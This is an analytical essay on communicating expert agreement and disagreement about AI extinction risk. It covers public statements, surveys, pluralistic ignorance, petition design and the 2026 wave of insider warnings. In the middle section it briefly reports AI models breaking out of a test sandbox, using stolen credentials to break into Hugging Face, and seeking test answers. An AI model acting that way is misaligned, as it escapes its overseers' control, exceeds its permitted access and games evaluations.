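Researchers who give very different probabilities of extinction may still agree that the risk is serious. A communicator can report a claim that nearly all of them accept. In Field's survey, for example, 78% of the experts agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, although they disagreed widely about the risks.

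People who disagree about the probability of extinction can still agree that the risk is serious, because people will usually accept a recommendation once their probability passes some threshold. Suppose four researchers put the chance of extinction at 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50%. If each would call the risk a priority at 0.5% or more, three will sign a statement saying so. If each would support a ban on the most advanced AI at 5% or more, only two will sign a call for one. The milder statement gets more signatures, but readers learn less from each one. They can infer only that each signer's estimate is at least 0.5%, and can't tell the researcher at 1% from the one at 50%.

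### The 2023 Statement on AI Risk

The Center for AI Safety used this technique in its one-sentence statement of May 2023. The table divides the sentence into its parts.

| Words | What a signer accepts | What a signer can still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" | There is some risk, and people can reduce it | How likely extinction is, when it might happen, and whether misuse or loss of control would cause it |
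| "should be a global priority" | The problem deserves attention in more than one country | Who should act, what they should do and how much they should spend |
| "alongside other societal-scale risks" | AI belongs on a list with other great dangers | Whether it is as important as the others |
| "such as pandemics and nuclear war" | These are reasonable things to compare it with | Whether AI is more or less dangerous than either |

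The one-sentence statement contains no probability, date or policy, so people with almost any estimate above zero could sign it. Rethink Priorities cites public estimates ranging from 2%, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, to more than 90%, by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky.

A sceptic can also accept the comparison. The superforecasters in the 2022 forecasting tournament doubted that AI would cause extinction by 2100, but they still thought it more likely to do so than nuclear war (0.38% against 0.074%). However, they thought nuclear war more likely than AI to kill over a tenth of humanity (4% against 2.13%), so someone who compares the dangers by expected deaths might rank nuclear war higher.

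The vaguest word is "alongside". It could mean that AI is as important as nuclear war, or only that both belong on the same list. The organisers chose the stronger reading for the headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), which put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War".

The signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, then the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Professors from Chinese universities signed too, as did specialists in pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology. The organisers confirmed signatures by email or personal contact. However, nobody knows how many people read the statement and declined to sign, so the list can't show what share of experts agree.

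The press release noted that leaders from Meta had not signed. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote that superhuman AI was nowhere near the top of the list of existential risks, largely because it did not exist yet. Other critics objected to the emphasis on extinction. Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan argued in an essay that the greatest risks come from the people who control the technology. The statement's preamble partly addressed this objection by acknowledging "a broad spectrum of important and urgent risks from AI". DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) pointed out that the preamble was more than twice as long as the statement. Far fewer people will have read the preamble.

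### The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 another non-profit, the Future of Life Institute, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which demands much more. Its signers call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. According to the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the ban should end only once there is strong public support for going ahead and a "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control.

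Although the policy is far more specific, the signers commit themselves to less about extinction. The statement doesn't mention it, and the introductory paragraph does so only at the end of a list that also includes economic obsolescence, lost freedoms and national security. Someone who thinks extinction is impossible could therefore sign out of concern for jobs. This helps explain why the supporters listed in Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also included Steve Bannon, the former Trump adviser. One signer argues in *The perpetual technological cage* that everyone would share the risks of superintelligence developed without global consent, but not the benefits. This argument about fairness would hold at almost any probability of disaster.

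The 2025 statement also makes disagreement among experts a reason to keep restricting superintelligence, whereas such disagreement usually gives governments a reason to wait before restricting something. Under the proposal, the people who want to build superintelligence have to win over the doubters before the restriction is lifted.

The statement doesn't define "broad" or "scientific", or name anyone to judge whether scientists have reached a consensus. On any ordinary definition, they were far from consensus in 2023, when only 42% of AI researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome from high-level machine intelligence below 5%. A precise version would have to specify which experts count, what share of them must agree, and how high a chance of disaster they could still assign. Each choice could determine whether the ban is lifted or becomes permanent, so people who support the present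 wording might fight bitterly over the details.

### Describing disagreement within one report

A scientific assessment, unlike a petition, is supposed to describe what its contributors dispute. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) had guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. Its senior advisers included Hinton, who is among the most alarmed, and the sceptics Thomas Dietterich and Narayanan. The report attributes only one belief to all contributors, that constructive and transparent scientific discussion of AI is necessary.

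They first say, "Expert opinion on the likelihood of loss of control varies greatly." They then briefly report that some experts find extinction plausible, while others think that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Finally, they trace the dispute to different expectations about what AI systems will be able to do, how those systems will tend to behave and where people will deploy them. This last step is the most useful because a reader can look for evidence on each point.

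They use the same method for jobs: "Economists disagree on the magnitude of future impacts." They explain that much of this dispute depends on whether AI will eventually do nearly all valuable work more cheaply than people.

The weakness of this method is that a reader who sees "some" and "others" in the passage on extinction can't tell whether the worried experts are 5% of the field or 50%. Bengio and colleagues may have had good reason to avoid giving a figure, since it depends so much on the question asked and the experts surveyed. But they could have added a survey result with its date and wording.

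They are much firmer about the present, writing that current AI systems "do not pose immediate loss of control risks". That judgement rested on evidence published before December 2025, and the incidents of July and August 2026, in which models acted against real systems, have made it less certain. Anyone who quotes an agreed text on AI should give its date, even when quoting parts that nobody disputed at the time.

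Other groups have reached agreement by changing the claim. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists subjects to study, including how to assess the risk of losing control. An expert who thinks loss of control is implausible can accept that, since the research might prove them right. The executive summary of the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) warns of "catastrophic outcomes" and a lack of reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI, but does not mention extinction. The report's 40 authors declare their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" with the findings, presumably meaning that it was not unanimous, and no member has to endorse every point.

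These three texts are less independent than they look, so a communicator who cites them as separate confirmations is partly counting the same people more than once. Bengio signed the 2023 statement, chaired the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the United Nations panel. Two other members of the panel were senior advisers to the report.

### Rating evidence and agreement separately

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has a more formal method. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, asked the panel's authors to judge each finding in steps:

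1. Rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency.
2. Rate the agreement as low, medium or high.
3. If the evidence is robust and the agreement is high, give a level of confidence, from "very low" to "very high", or a probability. If only one of them is strong, do so where possible.
4. If the evidence is limited and the agreement is low, report those two ratings and stop.

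Confidence is different from probability. A mathematician can be very confident that a lottery ticket has a one-in-ten-million chance of winning. Likewise, low confidence in an estimate of extinction risk doesn't mean the risk is low. Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors not to use "about as likely as not", which they define as a probability of 33% to 66%, to express a lack of knowledge. AI researchers who answer "50%" because they have no idea make the same mistake.

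Much of the evidence Bengio and colleagues describe could be rated this way, though they don't use these ratings. The table gives one reasonable set of ratings for three claims about AI.

| Claim | Evidence | Agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals use AI to produce material for scams and blackmail | Robust: many documented cases | High | Very high confidence, or a plain statement of fact |
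| AI has reduced employment among early-career workers in the jobs most exposed to it | Medium: several studies find a decline since late 2022, but most studies estimate AI use indirectly | Medium | Medium confidence |
| There is at least a 1% chance that people lose control of AI and it causes their extinction this century | Limited: theory, laboratory studies and forecasts | Low | "Limited evidence, low agreement", with no level of confidence |

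The wording of a claim can change its rating. If the first claim were about how common such crimes are, the evidence for it would be weaker, because systematic data are scarce. If the third claim said only that AI "could" cause extinction, many more experts would accept it, but it would be true even if the chance were one in a billion. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn against findings "so general that they lose substantive meaning".

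They also recommend rating a cause separately from its possible effects. For AI, the first question would be whether systems sometimes evade their developers' restrictions. After the incidents of 2026, the evidence that they do is strong. Whether people could regain control of a far more capable system that did the same is a separate question, with limited evidence and low agreement. A single rating for both questions would hide the progress researchers have made on the first.

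The scheme also has problems. Groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it, so Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest that authors write down their own judgements before any discussion. Readers can also lose track of the terms. Future Earth's *Medium confusion* criticises the confidence scale for sometimes causing confusion when added to the scales for evidence and agreement. For a general audience, "There is little direct evidence, and experts disagree" is probably better than the official labels.

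The scheme cannot rate the 2023 statement either, because "should be a global priority" is a recommendation, and evidence about AI cannot settle how much people ought to care about the future.

### What the public made of the 2023 statement

Rethink Priorities also asked about the statement in its June 2023 poll, days after the statement appeared. An estimated 59% of American adults agreed with it and 26% disagreed. When the poll asked about support instead, 58% supported it and 22% opposed it. People aged 18 to 24 were the most likely to disagree, but a majority of them still agreed.

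This agreement did not reflect much anxiety. An estimated 68% of adults worried in their daily lives only a little or not at all about AI's negative effects. In the organisation's April poll, an estimated 66% had called extinction from AI "not at all likely". If opinion had not changed by June, at least 25% of Americans (59 + 66 − 100) held that view and still agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority. Some may have reasoned that even a remote chance of extinction deserves attention. Others may simply have approved of preventing a disaster.

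Rethink Priorities then asked a new sample to explain their answers. About 31% disagreed with the statement this time. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorts the comments from those who disagreed by theme, and one comment can fall under several. The last column is each theme's share multiplied by 31%, which shows how common the objection was in the whole sample.

| Reason | Share of those who disagreed | Share of everyone asked |
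|---|---|---|
| Other problems are more important | 36% | 11% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23% | 7% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 22% | 7% |
| People will control AI | 9% | 3% |
| AI has benefits | 9% | 3% |
| AI is not capable of causing harm | 5% | 2% |

The most common objection was to the ranking. One person wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad." Others thought climate change was more urgent, which may be why younger people who disagreed were more likely than older ones to mention other priorities (43% versus 28%). Only about 7% of everyone asked rejected the statement because they thought AI would not cause extinction. Some of these people still wanted AI to be monitored carefully, so people who disagree with the statement don't always oppose precautions.

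The comparison that makes the risk sound serious may therefore also put many people off. When Rethink Priorities examined public opinion in Britain, people were also substantially less concerned about AI than about nuclear weapons or the climate. But people don't always know why they hold an opinion, and those who objected to the ranking might have found another reason to disagree without it. A better test would be to show half of a sample the statement without its last ten words, which make the comparison.

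The "not yet" replies are easier to address. One person doubted the danger because Siri could not reliably take dictation. Many seemed to assume that a danger needs no attention until it exists, which few people would say about a pandemic. A communicator could explain why preparation has to start early without claiming that the danger is close.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete (2025)* argues that messages about extinction, including the 2023 statement, are unlikely to build a public movement for AI safety. The low level of worry in the American poll is consistent with that. Similarly, telling people that climate scientists see a "crisis" didn't make them more worried or more supportive of action. But the organisers mainly wanted to open up discussion of the most severe risks, an aim they repeated in the launch post, *Statement on AI Extinction*, and a statement can do that even if most of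 the public is unmoved.

### Is the agreement real?

Critics say broad statements hide the disagreements that matter most for policy. The heads of three leading AI companies signed the 2023 statement while building the technology it warned about. Two months earlier, Bengio and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. The three executives did not sign that letter. Both groups could sincerely call preventing extinction a priority, but one could mean that careful companies should reach advanced AI first and the other that everyone should slow down.

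The same vagueness lets politicians cite the signatures in support of almost any law. Readers who hear that "the experts agree" may reasonably expect them to agree on a remedy, and feel misled when they learn that the experts don't.

Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor, who was in the writing group for the International AI Safety Report, object to the probabilities themselves. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they point out that insurers can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, and astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid impact from physics. People forecasting extinction from AI have neither past cases nor an accepted theory, so they rely on personal judgement, and nobody can check how accurate that judgement is for such rare events. They conclude that governments shouldn't use these numbers to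 justify costly restrictions.

This is a strong argument against treating 5% as a measurement, but a weaker one against a statement that contains no number. Such a statement still depends on a judgement about the size of the risk. People who call extinction risk a priority must think it is large enough to deserve attention, and people who would do nothing must think it is small enough to ignore. Both groups are relying on a threshold that they can't calculate precisely.

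Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense across a range of estimates and would do good even if the risk were negligible. This is close to the technique they might seem to reject, since it amounts to looking for measures with a threshold near zero. People who put the risk at 0.1% and people who put it at 50% can both support such measures, but those at 50% will think them far from sufficient.

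The best defence of the 2023 statement is that it was specific enough for informed people to reject, as LeCun did. Signing it meant rejecting the view, held by many experts at the time, that extinction from AI is too far-fetched to deserve attention. More people would have signed a sentence such as "AI should benefit everyone", but almost nobody would have disagreed with it.

One can find out whether signers agree on anything more by asking them about a more specific statement. Suppose 90 people sign a statement like the one from 2023. When asked which measure they favour most, 30 choose more safety research, 30 choose compulsory testing and 30 choose a ban on superintelligence. That result is compatible with two very different situations.

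| Measure | Supporters if people also accept everything milder than their favourite | Supporters if people accept only their favourite |
|---|---|---|
| More safety research | 90 | 30 |
| Compulsory testing | 60 | 30 |
| A ban on superintelligence | 30 | 30 |

In the first situation, all the signers support research and most support testing. In the second, they agree that something should be done, but no measure has majority support. A pollster can tell the two situations apart only by asking each person about every measure.

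AI researchers seem closer to the first situation. In the 2023 survey, 70% wanted safety research to have a higher priority, while only a little over a third chose slower progress. Researchers therefore still largely agree when the question is narrowed to safety research, though they might not agree on how much to spend or on what. The agreement does not extend to a ban. An accurate report would say that Hinton, Bengio, Russell and the three company heads all signed the 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority, but that only Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed the 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence.

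## Making researchers' private concern known to one another

Revealing how many AI researchers worry about extinction could lead more of them to speak, even if nobody changed their mind about the risk. This only works if worried researchers keep quiet because they wrongly think few others are worried, which is called pluralistic ignorance. But the best available survey suggests that, on average, AI researchers did not underestimate one another's concern.

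### How silence sustains itself

Suppose that six of the ten researchers in a laboratory worry about extinction but keep quiet because they don't want to look foolish. Each of the six knows why they are silent themselves but not why the others are, and the obvious guess is that the others aren't worried. Each therefore feels outnumbered, which is another reason to keep quiet. This pluralistic ignorance can last for years without anybody lying.

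Other people's calm can also change what someone believes. In an experiment by Latané and Darley (1968), students filled in questionnaires while smoke came into the room through a vent. Among students who sat alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those who sat with two actors who ignored it. Many who didn't report it said afterwards that they had thought the smoke was something harmless, such as steam. If AI researchers respond to one another in the same way, silence may reduce their private concern as well as hide it, and an anonymous survey would not measure that reduction.

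Telling researchers individually how many of them are worried may not be enough to get them talking. If each of the ten researchers receives a private email saying that six of them are worried, all ten know the number, but none of them knows that the others know it. Someone who would speak only with support from colleagues may still keep quiet, because those colleagues might still feel outnumbered. An announcement at a meeting solves this problem by making the number common knowledge, since everyone sees everyone else hear it.

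### Why one person can make the difference

In a model by the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978), a single person can determine whether many others act. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. Suppose 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 speaks unprompted, which leads the person with a threshold of 1 to speak. Those two lead the person with a threshold of 2 to speak, and so on until all 100 have spoken.

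If the second person's threshold rises from 1 to 2, the first person still speaks, but nobody joins in because everyone else is waiting for at least two speakers. The average threshold rises only from 49.5 to 49.51, but the number of speakers falls from 100 to one. Granovetter's own example was a riot, and he pointed out that a newspaper would probably describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching one troublemaker break a window.

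Silence and sudden outbursts are both poor evidence of what a group thinks. A researcher's threshold, meaning how many others must speak out before they do, doesn't measure how worried they are either. A terrified researcher whose visa depends on their employer may have a threshold of 90, while a mildly concerned one with savings and fame may have a threshold of 0.

The model assumes that everyone knows exactly how many people have spoken and gives each speaker equal weight. In a real company, a chief scientist speaking out probably sways more people than twenty interns would, and people mostly notice who speaks on their own team. The model therefore can't predict how many researchers would follow a given warning, but it explains why organisers of statements care so much about the first few signatories.

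### When correcting beliefs changes behaviour

In the best-known field experiment, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) recruited 500 young married men in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia. In private, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, but on average they guessed that only 63% of the other men in their session agreed. The researchers told a random half the true figure, then let all the men choose between a gift card and signing their wives up for a job-matching service. Among men who had not heard the figure, 23% chose the service, compared with 32% of those who had.

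Three to five months later, about 16% of the wives of the informed men had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% of the other wives. The difference in how many had such a job was small enough to be due to chance. Still, one true sentence about other people's opinions had changed what families did months later, a larger effect than most consensus messages have had.

A Saudi husband could sign his wife up without waiting for other men to do the same, so learning their views privately was enough. A researcher deciding whether to speak out about extinction has more need for others to join in, and might stay silent until the information was public. The Saudi men had also been wrong about the views of a very large majority, while worried AI researchers may be a minority.

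Similar mistakes are common on climate change. In a survey across 125 countries by Andre, Boneva and colleagues (2024), 69% of people said they would give 1% of their income each month to fight global warming, but they guessed that only 43% of others in their country would. Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022) found that 66% to 80% of Americans supported major climate policies, while the average guess was between 37% and 43%. These mistakes are probably real. People who have no idea tend to guess near 50%, which would make any large majority look underestimated, but that wouldn't explain average guesses below 50%.

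As with messages to the public, correcting researchers' beliefs about their colleagues' concern can also have the opposite of the intended effect. Worried researchers who learned that they had overestimated this concern might speak up less, so the effect depends on what researchers already believe.

### What researchers guess about their colleagues

The only large survey to have asked AI researchers what they thought their colleagues believed was the NLP Community Metasurvey of May and June 2022, reported in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022). It asked researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, whether they agreed with a series of statements and what percentage of their colleagues would agree. The idea came from a survey of philosophers, whose organisers suspected that a field's received wisdom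 often reflects what people think others think.

Michael and colleagues' results cover 327 people who had recently published at least two papers at the main NLP venues, about 5% of everyone who qualified. The 2023 version of their paper gives both the actual and the guessed levels of agreement. In the table, AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which they deliberately left undefined.

| Statement | Share who agreed | Average guess |
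|---|---|---|
| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war | 36% | 37% |
| Understanding AGI and its risks should be a significant priority for NLP researchers | 58% | 56% |
| Recent work on large models is a significant step towards AGI | 57% | 57% |
| Automation by AI could plausibly change society this century as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 73% | 57% |
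| Governments should regulate NLP systems | 41% | 35% |

On catastrophe, respondents' average guess about their colleagues was almost exactly right and, if anything, slightly too high, whereas pluralistic ignorance would have made it too low. Respondents did underestimate how many colleagues expected AI to transform society and, to a lesser extent, how many wanted regulation. The method could detect large mistakes, because respondents made some on other subjects. For example, they guessed that 47% of their colleagues thought bigger versions of existing systems could solve practically any important problem in NLP, when only 17% did.

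The guesses on catastrophe may have been further above the truth than the table suggests. Respondents chose from five bands, such as 20–40%, and the researchers counted each answer as the middle of its band. If every respondent had known the true figure of 36%, they would all have chosen 20–40% and their average would have been recorded as 30%, compared with the actual average of 37%.

On the other hand, random guesses average 50%, so they could have hidden an underestimate by everyone else. For everyone else to have averaged less than 30%, more than 35% of respondents would have had to guess at random (0.35 × 50 + 0.65 × 30 = 37). That seems too many, since only 26% said they were "slightly" or "not at all" confident in their guesses, and those people were no less accurate than the rest.

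The average estimate can be accurate even when many individuals are wrong. Across all the questions, people in every confidence group were off by an average of about 19 to 21 percentage points, partly because the bands were so wide, and the most confident group did worst. For example, 31% of respondents put their colleagues' support for regulation in the lowest band, 0–20%, when it was actually 41%. People who underestimate support this much might keep quiet even if the field's average estimate is accurate.

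The statement about catastrophe was also a loose measure of concern about extinction. Some respondents told Michael and colleagues that they would have agreed with something milder than nuclear war. Others objected to treating AI as if it made decisions. A member of the research team adds in *Survey of NLP Researchers* that some people were thinking of an AI system failing in unfamiliar conditions and launching weapons. One reader of that post pointed out that "plausible" might mean a 1% chance to one person and "not impossible" to another. This vagueness weakens the 36% figure more than it weakens the comparison between predicted and actual answers, since respondents were guessing how colleagues would answer the same sentence.

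The survey's sample may make researchers seem to know one another's views better than they do. Respondents most often heard about the survey on Twitter, and people who follow arguments there may know their colleagues' views unusually well. Americans made up 58% of respondents but only 35% of the members of the field's main association. Academics made up 73% of respondents, so the survey provides little evidence about the companies where the events of 2026 took place.

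The answers are also more than four years old and predate ChatGPT. No later survey appears to have asked a broad group of AI researchers for both their own views on catastrophe and their guesses about colleagues' views. A small 2021 survey of people working on AI safety drew a few informal predictions, and one reader said in the discussion of *Existential risk from AI survey results* that they had predicted much lower estimates of the danger than respondents gave. One prediction can't show what safety researchers generally believed, and they hear about extinction far more often than most AI researchers do.

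Pluralistic ignorance may still exist in particular places. The PhD student who told Field and colleagues that raising self-improving AI could get an academic taken for a crackpot was describing a real risk to reputation, which is different from being mistaken about what others think. A researcher may know that a third of the department is worried and still not want to be the one who brings it up.

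### From the July statement to the September warnings

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the models found an unknown vulnerability, got onto the internet and used stolen credentials to break into the AI company Hugging Face. They were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking.

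*Pacing the Frontier* followed on 28 July. Its signers warn of a "real risk" that AI progress accelerates "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", but they don't mention extinction. They ask for the tools to slow AI progress but don't call for a slowdown. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause".

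A first-day copy of *Pacing the Frontier* lists 1,134 signatories, 867 named and 267 anonymous. Of the total, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. The count passed 1,200 the next day. Schulman hoped *Pacing the Frontier* would create common knowledge, but people also signed for other reasons. In the comments, an OpenAI researcher wrote that people must coordinate to slow the race in order "to survive", while a Google researcher wanted assurances that the technology would serve the public interest.

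Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger, the two people at the centre of the September warnings, had already signed under their own names. Senior people at OpenAI also began to sound more alarmed in early September. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, report that OpenAI's leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, said AI was speeding into a scary, uncontrollable phase. On 8 September Aidan Clark, a vice president of research there, posted that he was asking himself "for the first time" whether things were moving too fast, according to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026).

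Hours later Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced his resignation. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he called the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure it was under, though he didn't accuse either company of faking it. He also said that researchers see the hazards and carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop.

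Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces the posts with their timestamps. Hubinger endorsed Coxon's claim 83 minutes after Coxon made it, and added that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Jason Wolfe of OpenAI replied to Hubinger about three hours later. Anna Wang and Drake Thomas of Anthropic posted later that day. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, wrote that many researchers believed they were building something that could kill everyone.

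*Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board on 9 September, then spoke of a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI "in the very near term". By 10 September, Zeteo had listed nine insiders who had warned about AI within 72 hours.

### Why so many people spoke at once

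Coxon himself described people starting to speak openly. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. The quick series of replies also resembles the crowd Granovetter described, with each post making the next one easier.

But pluralistic ignorance requires people to be wrong about what their colleagues think, and these researchers mostly don't seem to have been. Wang called fear of extinction "a common sentiment amongst my peers", which she could hardly have known if nobody discussed it. Hinton and Amodei had published their own estimates long before. The researchers may have been more guarded with the public than with one another, in which case outsiders learned much more from the posts than insiders did. Insiders did learn that politicians, journalists and rival companies had now heard the same thing.

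Concern may also have been less widespread at OpenAI than at Anthropic. According to the Chinese news site Huxiu's *多位AI研究人员警告人工智能可能带来灭绝风险* (2026), Coxon thought that many people at OpenAI had not really absorbed the idea that civilisation was at stake, and that Anthropic understood the risk but raced anyway. If he was right, more openness at OpenAI might reveal less worry than he hoped.

New evidence probably explains part of the change. Clark's "for the first time" describes changing his mind, not admitting an old belief. The Hugging Face break-in had happened weeks earlier, after a year of rapid progress in AI. But new evidence alone doesn't explain why several people posted within a day of Coxon's resignation, since nothing new about the models seems to have come out that day.

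Imitation explains the timing better. The replies quoted earlier posts, so the people replying were plainly reacting to one another. They could still be sincere, since people may copy the decision to speak without copying the opinion. Wolfe's reply suggests this. He wrote that he didn't know his probability of literal extinction, but that humanity would be "quite lucky" to avoid all the bad outcomes. Someone just following the crowd would probably have repeated Hubinger's 10%.

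The theory that the warnings were marketing for Anthropic's share sale fits Coxon poorly. Huxiu reports that he left about two months before some of his Anthropic shares would have vested, and that he says he no longer gains from a higher valuation. Employees of OpenAI and a former employee of Google DeepMind had no obvious reason to advertise Anthropic, and the statement "we have no plan" seems unlikely to attract investors.

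The denials by current staff are weaker evidence. Thomas wrote that he would burn his shares "to the ground" for a 1% better chance of survival. But nobody was offering him that trade, and Zeteo asks whether he would do it once the sale made him rich. Even a sincere warning can also be good for business.

The most plausible explanation is that new evidence raised concern during the summer and Coxon's resignation then made it easier to express. A good way to test this is to survey a random sample of staff anonymously about what they thought a year ago, what they think now, and what they believed their colleagues thought at each point. Because memory is unreliable, it would be even better to start asking about current views now and repeat the questions every few months.

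Even if researchers were completely open about their concern, the problem Coxon described would remain. Two companies may each know that the other is frightened and still keep racing because neither trusts the other to stop. Researchers can clear up a misunderstanding by saying what they think, but ending a race between companies also requires an agreement that each side can check. That is why the July signers asked for tools to pace development as well as recognition of the danger.

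### Choosing the form of a statement

People who organise a collective statement can lower the cost of signing in several ways, but each has a drawback.

| Choice | What it gains | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous signing | People with a visa, a nervous manager or unvested shares can take part | Colleagues can't see who agrees with them, and readers have to trust the organisers |
| Publishing names only above a set number | Nobody has to stand alone | If too few people sign, the attempt may make concern look rarer than it is |
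| Narrow wording | People with different reasons and estimates can sign | Readers learn little about how worried each signer is |
| Verified identity | Jokers and opponents can't add false names | Organisers hold a list that could leak, which may put off the most cautious people |

Almost a quarter of the first-day signers of *Pacing the Frontier* withheld their names, even though Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta had signed. Some may have feared strangers online more than their employers. Anonymous signatures raised the total but did less than named ones to create common knowledge, because a researcher who sees "Anonymous, Google" doesn't know whether that is the person at the next desk.

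Wording probably affects the number of signers even more. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published a letter that named human extinction as a possible result of losing control of AI. Two years later, a statement that left out extinction attracted more than a thousand signers. Other differences could also explain the gap, because the 2024 letter mainly demanded protection for employees who criticise their companies, and senior executives backed the 2026 statement. Nolan calls the 2026 wording careful and slightly vague, which made the statement easy to sign but also makes it weak evidence of concern about extinction in particular.

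Publishing names only once a set number of people have signed addresses Granovetter's problem. Cashman (2026), in *From Pluralistic Ignorance to Common Knowledge with Social Assurance Contracts*, proposes contracts in which people commit to a public position on condition that enough others do too. In the crowd where only one person spoke, suppose organisers promise to publish the names once 50 people have signed. Everyone with a threshold of 49 or less can now sign safely, because their name will appear only beside at least 49 others. There are exactly 50 such people, so the organisers publish the list. The person with a threshold of 50 then joins, followed by the rest, until all 100 have spoken, though no one's threshold or level of concern has changed.

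In this example, even a target of three would have been enough. But organisers don't know people's thresholds in advance. If they set the target too low, they will publish the names before most people feel safe. If they set it too high, the list will never come out, and news that the petition failed may convince worried researchers that they really are alone. Organisers could reduce the risk of failure by setting a low first target and adding names in batches, although every batch would have to be large enough to protect the people in it.

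Signers also have to trust whoever holds the names before publication. *SeCritMass* (2024) describes a cryptographic scheme meant to remove much of that risk. Signatures stay anonymous until a set number of people with verified identities have signed, after which anyone can decrypt the full list. The scheme also blocks fake and impersonated signatures, a few of which can give opponents an excuse to dismiss hundreds of real ones. The March 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI training briefly carried false signatures, including one in the name of the Chinese president, Xi Jinping.

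Putting senior people at the top of the list reassures junior staff that signing is safe, but it may also make not signing feel risky. When a chief executive has signed, some employees will sign to please the boss, which makes the signatures less independent.

### Why counting signatures can't replace a survey

Tyler Johnston, who founded an AI watchdog group, told Nolan that the July statement showed "such strong consensus" across the industry. But as with the 2023 statement, nobody knows how many people declined to sign.

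Suppose a company has 5,000 employees and 500 sign a statement. Support could be anywhere from 10%, if everyone who agreed signed, to 100%, if the other 4,500 also agreed but were busy, afraid or unaware of the statement. Now suppose a pollster picks 200 employees at random, 140 answer anonymously, and 98 of those agree. Support in the sample would be 49% if all 60 who didn't answer disagreed and 79% if they all agreed. Sampling error adds about seven points either way. The poll includes fewer people than signed the statement, but it gives a much better estimate of how many employees agree with it.

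Each company's share of the signatures is hard to interpret for the same reason. Anthropic supplied 47% of the first-day signers and Meta about 5%, which may reflect different opinions, different numbers of staff or how actively colleagues shared the link. The signers included recruiters, salespeople and a content producer as well as researchers, so the headline *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) describes them more accurately than "1,134 AI researchers" would.

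Unlike a survey, a petition shows worried employees which colleagues share their concern. An engineer who reads that 40% of colleagues are also worried still doesn't know whom to talk to. Organisers could start with an anonymous survey that asks employees for their own views and their guesses about colleagues' views. If employees underestimate their colleagues' concern, publishing the results to everyone at once would correct this and help organisers choose a realistic target for a signed statement. If the guesses are about right, as they were in 2022, organisers should look for other reasons why people keep quiet, such as fear for their jobs.

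## Covering both camps in the news without false balance

Most people learned of the September 2026 warnings from journalists, who had to decide how much space to give experts who disagreed. Critics accuse climate reporters of false balance when they treat a handful of dissenters as half of the debate. Experts have no near-unanimous view on AI extinction risk, so reporters can't simply give dissenters less space, as they can on climate, but they can still mislead readers about where experts stand.

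### Where the charge comes from

The best-known evidence of false balance comes from *Balance as bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004). The study found 3,543 news stories about global warming in four leading American newspapers from 1988 to 2002 and analysed a sample of 636.

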